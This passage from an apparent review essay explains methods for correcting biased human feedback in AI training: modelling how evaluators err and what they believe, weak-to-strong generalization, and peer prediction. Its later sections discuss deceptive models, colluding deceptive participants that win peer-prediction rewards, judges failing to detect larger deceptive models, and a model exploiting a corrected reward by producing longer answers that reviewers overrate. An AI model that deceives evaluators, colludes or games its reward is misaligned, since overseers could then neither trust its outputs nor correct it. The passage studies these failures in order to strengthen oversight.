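However, the network's own inaccuracy hurt its results considerably. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation that assumed perfect rationality, they recovered 98.1 percent for a person who was rational, compared with 86.9 percent for the network with known rewards. The exact calculation also did better for every biased person whose choices contained no random variation. Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the biases was not yet worth it. That seems too pessimistic for people who are both biased and noisy, since the exact calculation fell below 10 percent for two of the noisy types.

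Assuming that people are nearly right is riskier with reviewers than with simulated people on a grid. Shah and colleagues suspect the assumption worked on the grid partly because most of the simulated people eventually reached the best square, even by an odd route. Reviewers who meet a trap end up at the wrong answer, and a system that assumes they are nearly right will tend to mistake their bias toward longer answers for something they value. Using questions with known answers is safer, but these are again mostly easy questions, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases on different tasks.

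A bias can even be useful to a developer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their route reveals nothing about the preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, so the developer can infer the preference from their route.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

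Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose instead to model what the evaluator thinks the AI has done. They cite an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it was holding the ball and approved. If the developer knows what they believed, their approval is still good evidence that they value grasping, and training can reward actual grasping.

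In the mathematics, each output has a list of features. Let λ be how strongly each feature is really present, ε how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and R how much the evaluator values it. Then

feedback = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

true value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

A developer who knows the feedback and the beliefs can solve the first equation for R and put the result into the second.

Lang and Forré give the example of a person who reviews code and misses a security hole. Suppose, with invented scores, that the reviewer gives 3 points to a harmless working program and 3 points to a second working program whose security hole they overlook. A third program is like the second, but the reviewer spots the hole and gives it −2. Noticing a hole therefore lowers this reviewer's score by 5 points, so the corrected value of the second program is −2, although the reviewer still thinks it is fine.

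Without the third program, the feedback would fit any value for security holes, even a positive one, so training could reward them. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the developer can build every combination of features that really occurs by adding and subtracting what evaluators believed about the outputs they judged. So evaluators can overlook many individual flaws, as long as they sometimes notice each kind.

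This makes the method unusually promising for a bias that everybody shares. Unlike the surprisingly popular rule, it doesn't need a few people who see through the mistake. Reviewers who all accept a wrong diagnosis have still marked other diagnoses down for being wrong, which is enough to show that they mind wrong diagnoses. But they can't supply the fact that this diagnosis is wrong, or a record of what they believed about it. If they never recognise some kind of flaw in any output, the method also can't learn how much they would mind it.

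Lang and Forré suggest that AI models could fill both gaps. A capable model's internal representation of an output would stand in for λ. For ε, a developer could instruct the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, weaker version that might have similar blind spots. Their paper does not test the proposal, and it calls the ε part the most speculative, since an instruction may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the output internally. The proposal is in line with Google DeepMind's plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where oversight of sufficiently powerful systems "does not rely purely on human overseers" but also draws on AI capabilities. However, the model standing in for λ may have learned the same misconception from human writing, in which case its correction would not change the verdict.

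### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A strong model might not need anyone to model its evaluators' errors if it already understands the task that they are trying to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human evaluator. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure of success was

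share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. In one experiment with images, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling was 74.9 percent, so the student recovered 41.5 percent of the gap.

With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80 percent when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to the subject here. Even with extra training on the relevant conversations, and with the true labels used to choose when to stop training, students recovered only 30 to 40 percent of the gap. These models are now far out of date, but the question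 of which errors a student corrects is still relevant.

In the trap example, a student trained on one reviewer's choices gets labels that are 62 percent accurate (70 percent on ordinary pairs and 30 percent on traps). Since it can't learn the reviewer's random slips, the best it can do is find the rule that matches the most labels. "Choose the explanation that looks better" matches 70 percent of them, compared with 62 percent for "choose the correct explanation."

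A student that learned the second rule would be right 80 percent of the time, like the unlimited panel, and wrong on every trap. It would score 18 points higher than its supervisor and recover 47 percent of the gap to a perfect student, about as much as GPT-4 recovered on the language tasks, yet do worse than the reviewer on the traps. A large gain can therefore come entirely from random errors averaging out. If the student could recognise correct explanations but not what looks good to reviewers, it would learn the first rule and score perfectly.

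Burns and colleagues found that their strongest students copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did. But those students had not already learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say. The researchers warned that such models might simply learn to predict the evaluator. In a separate test, Burns and colleagues gave students labels with random errors, errors that the student could reproduce exactly, or a mixture of the two. What the students learned depended heavily on the kind of error, not just the number of errors.

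Later theory points the same way. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's posterior mean, a kind of average prediction, which would keep any consistent bias. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three mechanisms in simple mathematical models. In one, the student smooths over noise that the teacher had fitted too closely. In the other two, the student has something the teacher lacks, either a structure better suited to the task or earlier training that covers features the teacher can't capture. Only those two could plausibly undo a systematic error, and in both of them the correction comes from the student. (Goel and colleagues likewise attribute such gains to complementary knowledge.)

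The length of training also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on a student's error that depend on how good the weak teacher is, and warns that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's mistakes. Stopping early preserves more of what the student already knew, but the developer needs correct labels to tell when to stop.

With several supervisors, the developer also has to decide which to trust. In the mathematical model of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student takes on only part of each supervisor's error, and which part depends on the student, so the best supervisor for one student may be a poor choice for another. The same correlation between two supervisors' errors can also lead to different outcomes for the student. The effective number of judges in a panel therefore does not determine how much of the panel's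 shared bias a model will inherit, which could be very little or nearly all of it.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction does away with the verdict altogether. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from economics to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, reads a second participant's answer, and makes the estimate again. The second participant earns

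score = log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 40 percent, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If the estimate falls to 10 percent, the score is −0.69. Every participant takes each role in turn. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict less informed ones, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while those who get it wrong have more trouble predicting the solver's answer.

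The honesty guarantee is a theorem about incentives. If all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, then honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove that when participants and experts start from different beliefs, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of them, their beliefs come from the same population, and there is a limit to how much those beliefs differ.

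To test peer prediction in training, Qiu and colleagues damaged a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. A conventional AI judge fifty times the expert's size worked less well. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold.

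Qiu and colleagues explain this surprising advantage of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror. Whether a witness is honest or lying makes little difference to the predictions of a juror who can work out the case alone, but it matters more when the juror has to rely on the witness. The advantage was inconsistent, however. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, scores were negatively correlated with whether answers were correct (−0.16), whereas the correlation for a conventional judge of that size was 0.24.

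### When every participant is wrong in the same way

In these theorems, an honest participant is one that reports what it believes, so a model that holds a common misconception is being honest when it repeats it.

Suppose the participants diagnose the crash, and most of them wrongly blame line 40. Before reading any answers, the expert gives a 50 percent chance that a participant will blame line 40. One participant's answer blames line 40, which raises the estimate to 80 percent, so that participant scores 0.47. Another correctly blames line 12, which lowers the estimate from 50 to 30 percent, so that participant scores −0.51. Training on these scores would teach models to blame line 40. A correct answer could avoid the penalty by also explaining why line 40 looks suspicious, since that would help the expert predict the other answers, but it would then be rewarded for predicting the error.

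The difficulty comes from the formula, which scores answers by how they relate to one another. If every participant swapped yes and no in all their answers, and the expert knew about the swap, every score would stay the same. The scores therefore can't distinguish a truth that everyone knows from an error that everyone makes, just as the spread of the reviewers' ratings could not reveal their shared bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's twin explanations have the same symmetry.

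Deliberate collusion raises a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a participant who lies alone, not a group that lies together. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and results were mixed with three. So the method can sometimes work without an honest majority, which majority voting needs.

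The deceivers in these tests were mostly models instructed to lie, and the honest models had learned much that was true, so the tests were easier than they would be with a panel whose honest members share a misconception. The results by subject may be a sign of this difference. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Popular misconceptions could produce the negative correlation, although Qiu and colleagues suspect that disagreement between models' starting beliefs explains why the method does better in the sciences.

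### What each method needs from outside

Each method corrects the training signal using a source other than the evaluators' verdicts, and each fails in its own way if that source shares the evaluators' bias.

| Method | What it needs from outside | If the source shares the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling how people choose | Correct answers on some tasks, or an assumption about how people err | The bias passes for a value |
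| Modelling what people believe | What each output really contains, and what evaluators thought it contained | The wrong verdict stands |
| Learning from a weaker supervisor | Knowledge from the student's earlier training | The student learns the evaluators' mistake |
| Peer prediction | Participants whose errors differ | The shared error earns reward |

Correct answers are the easiest of these to trust, and the other methods tend to need a few of them too. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* counts how many correct labels a developer needs to act on differences between supervisors. The company could get some correct answers by running the code. A model that had run the code would also be far more useful in peer prediction than another model that had only read the same long explanation.

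A model in training can still exploit a repaired signal. Suppose the company finds that reviewers overrate one-page explanations by two points, and subtracts two points from their scores. If the model then learns to write five-page explanations, which reviewers overrate by five points, it still gains three points from the bias. The company would have to measure the bias again as the answers changed. Burns and colleagues left open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would hold up against this kind of exploitation. Qiu and colleagues regard their training results as a sign that peer prediction does, but they trained on a fixed set of scored answers, so the model could not search for new ones that the expert would overrate.
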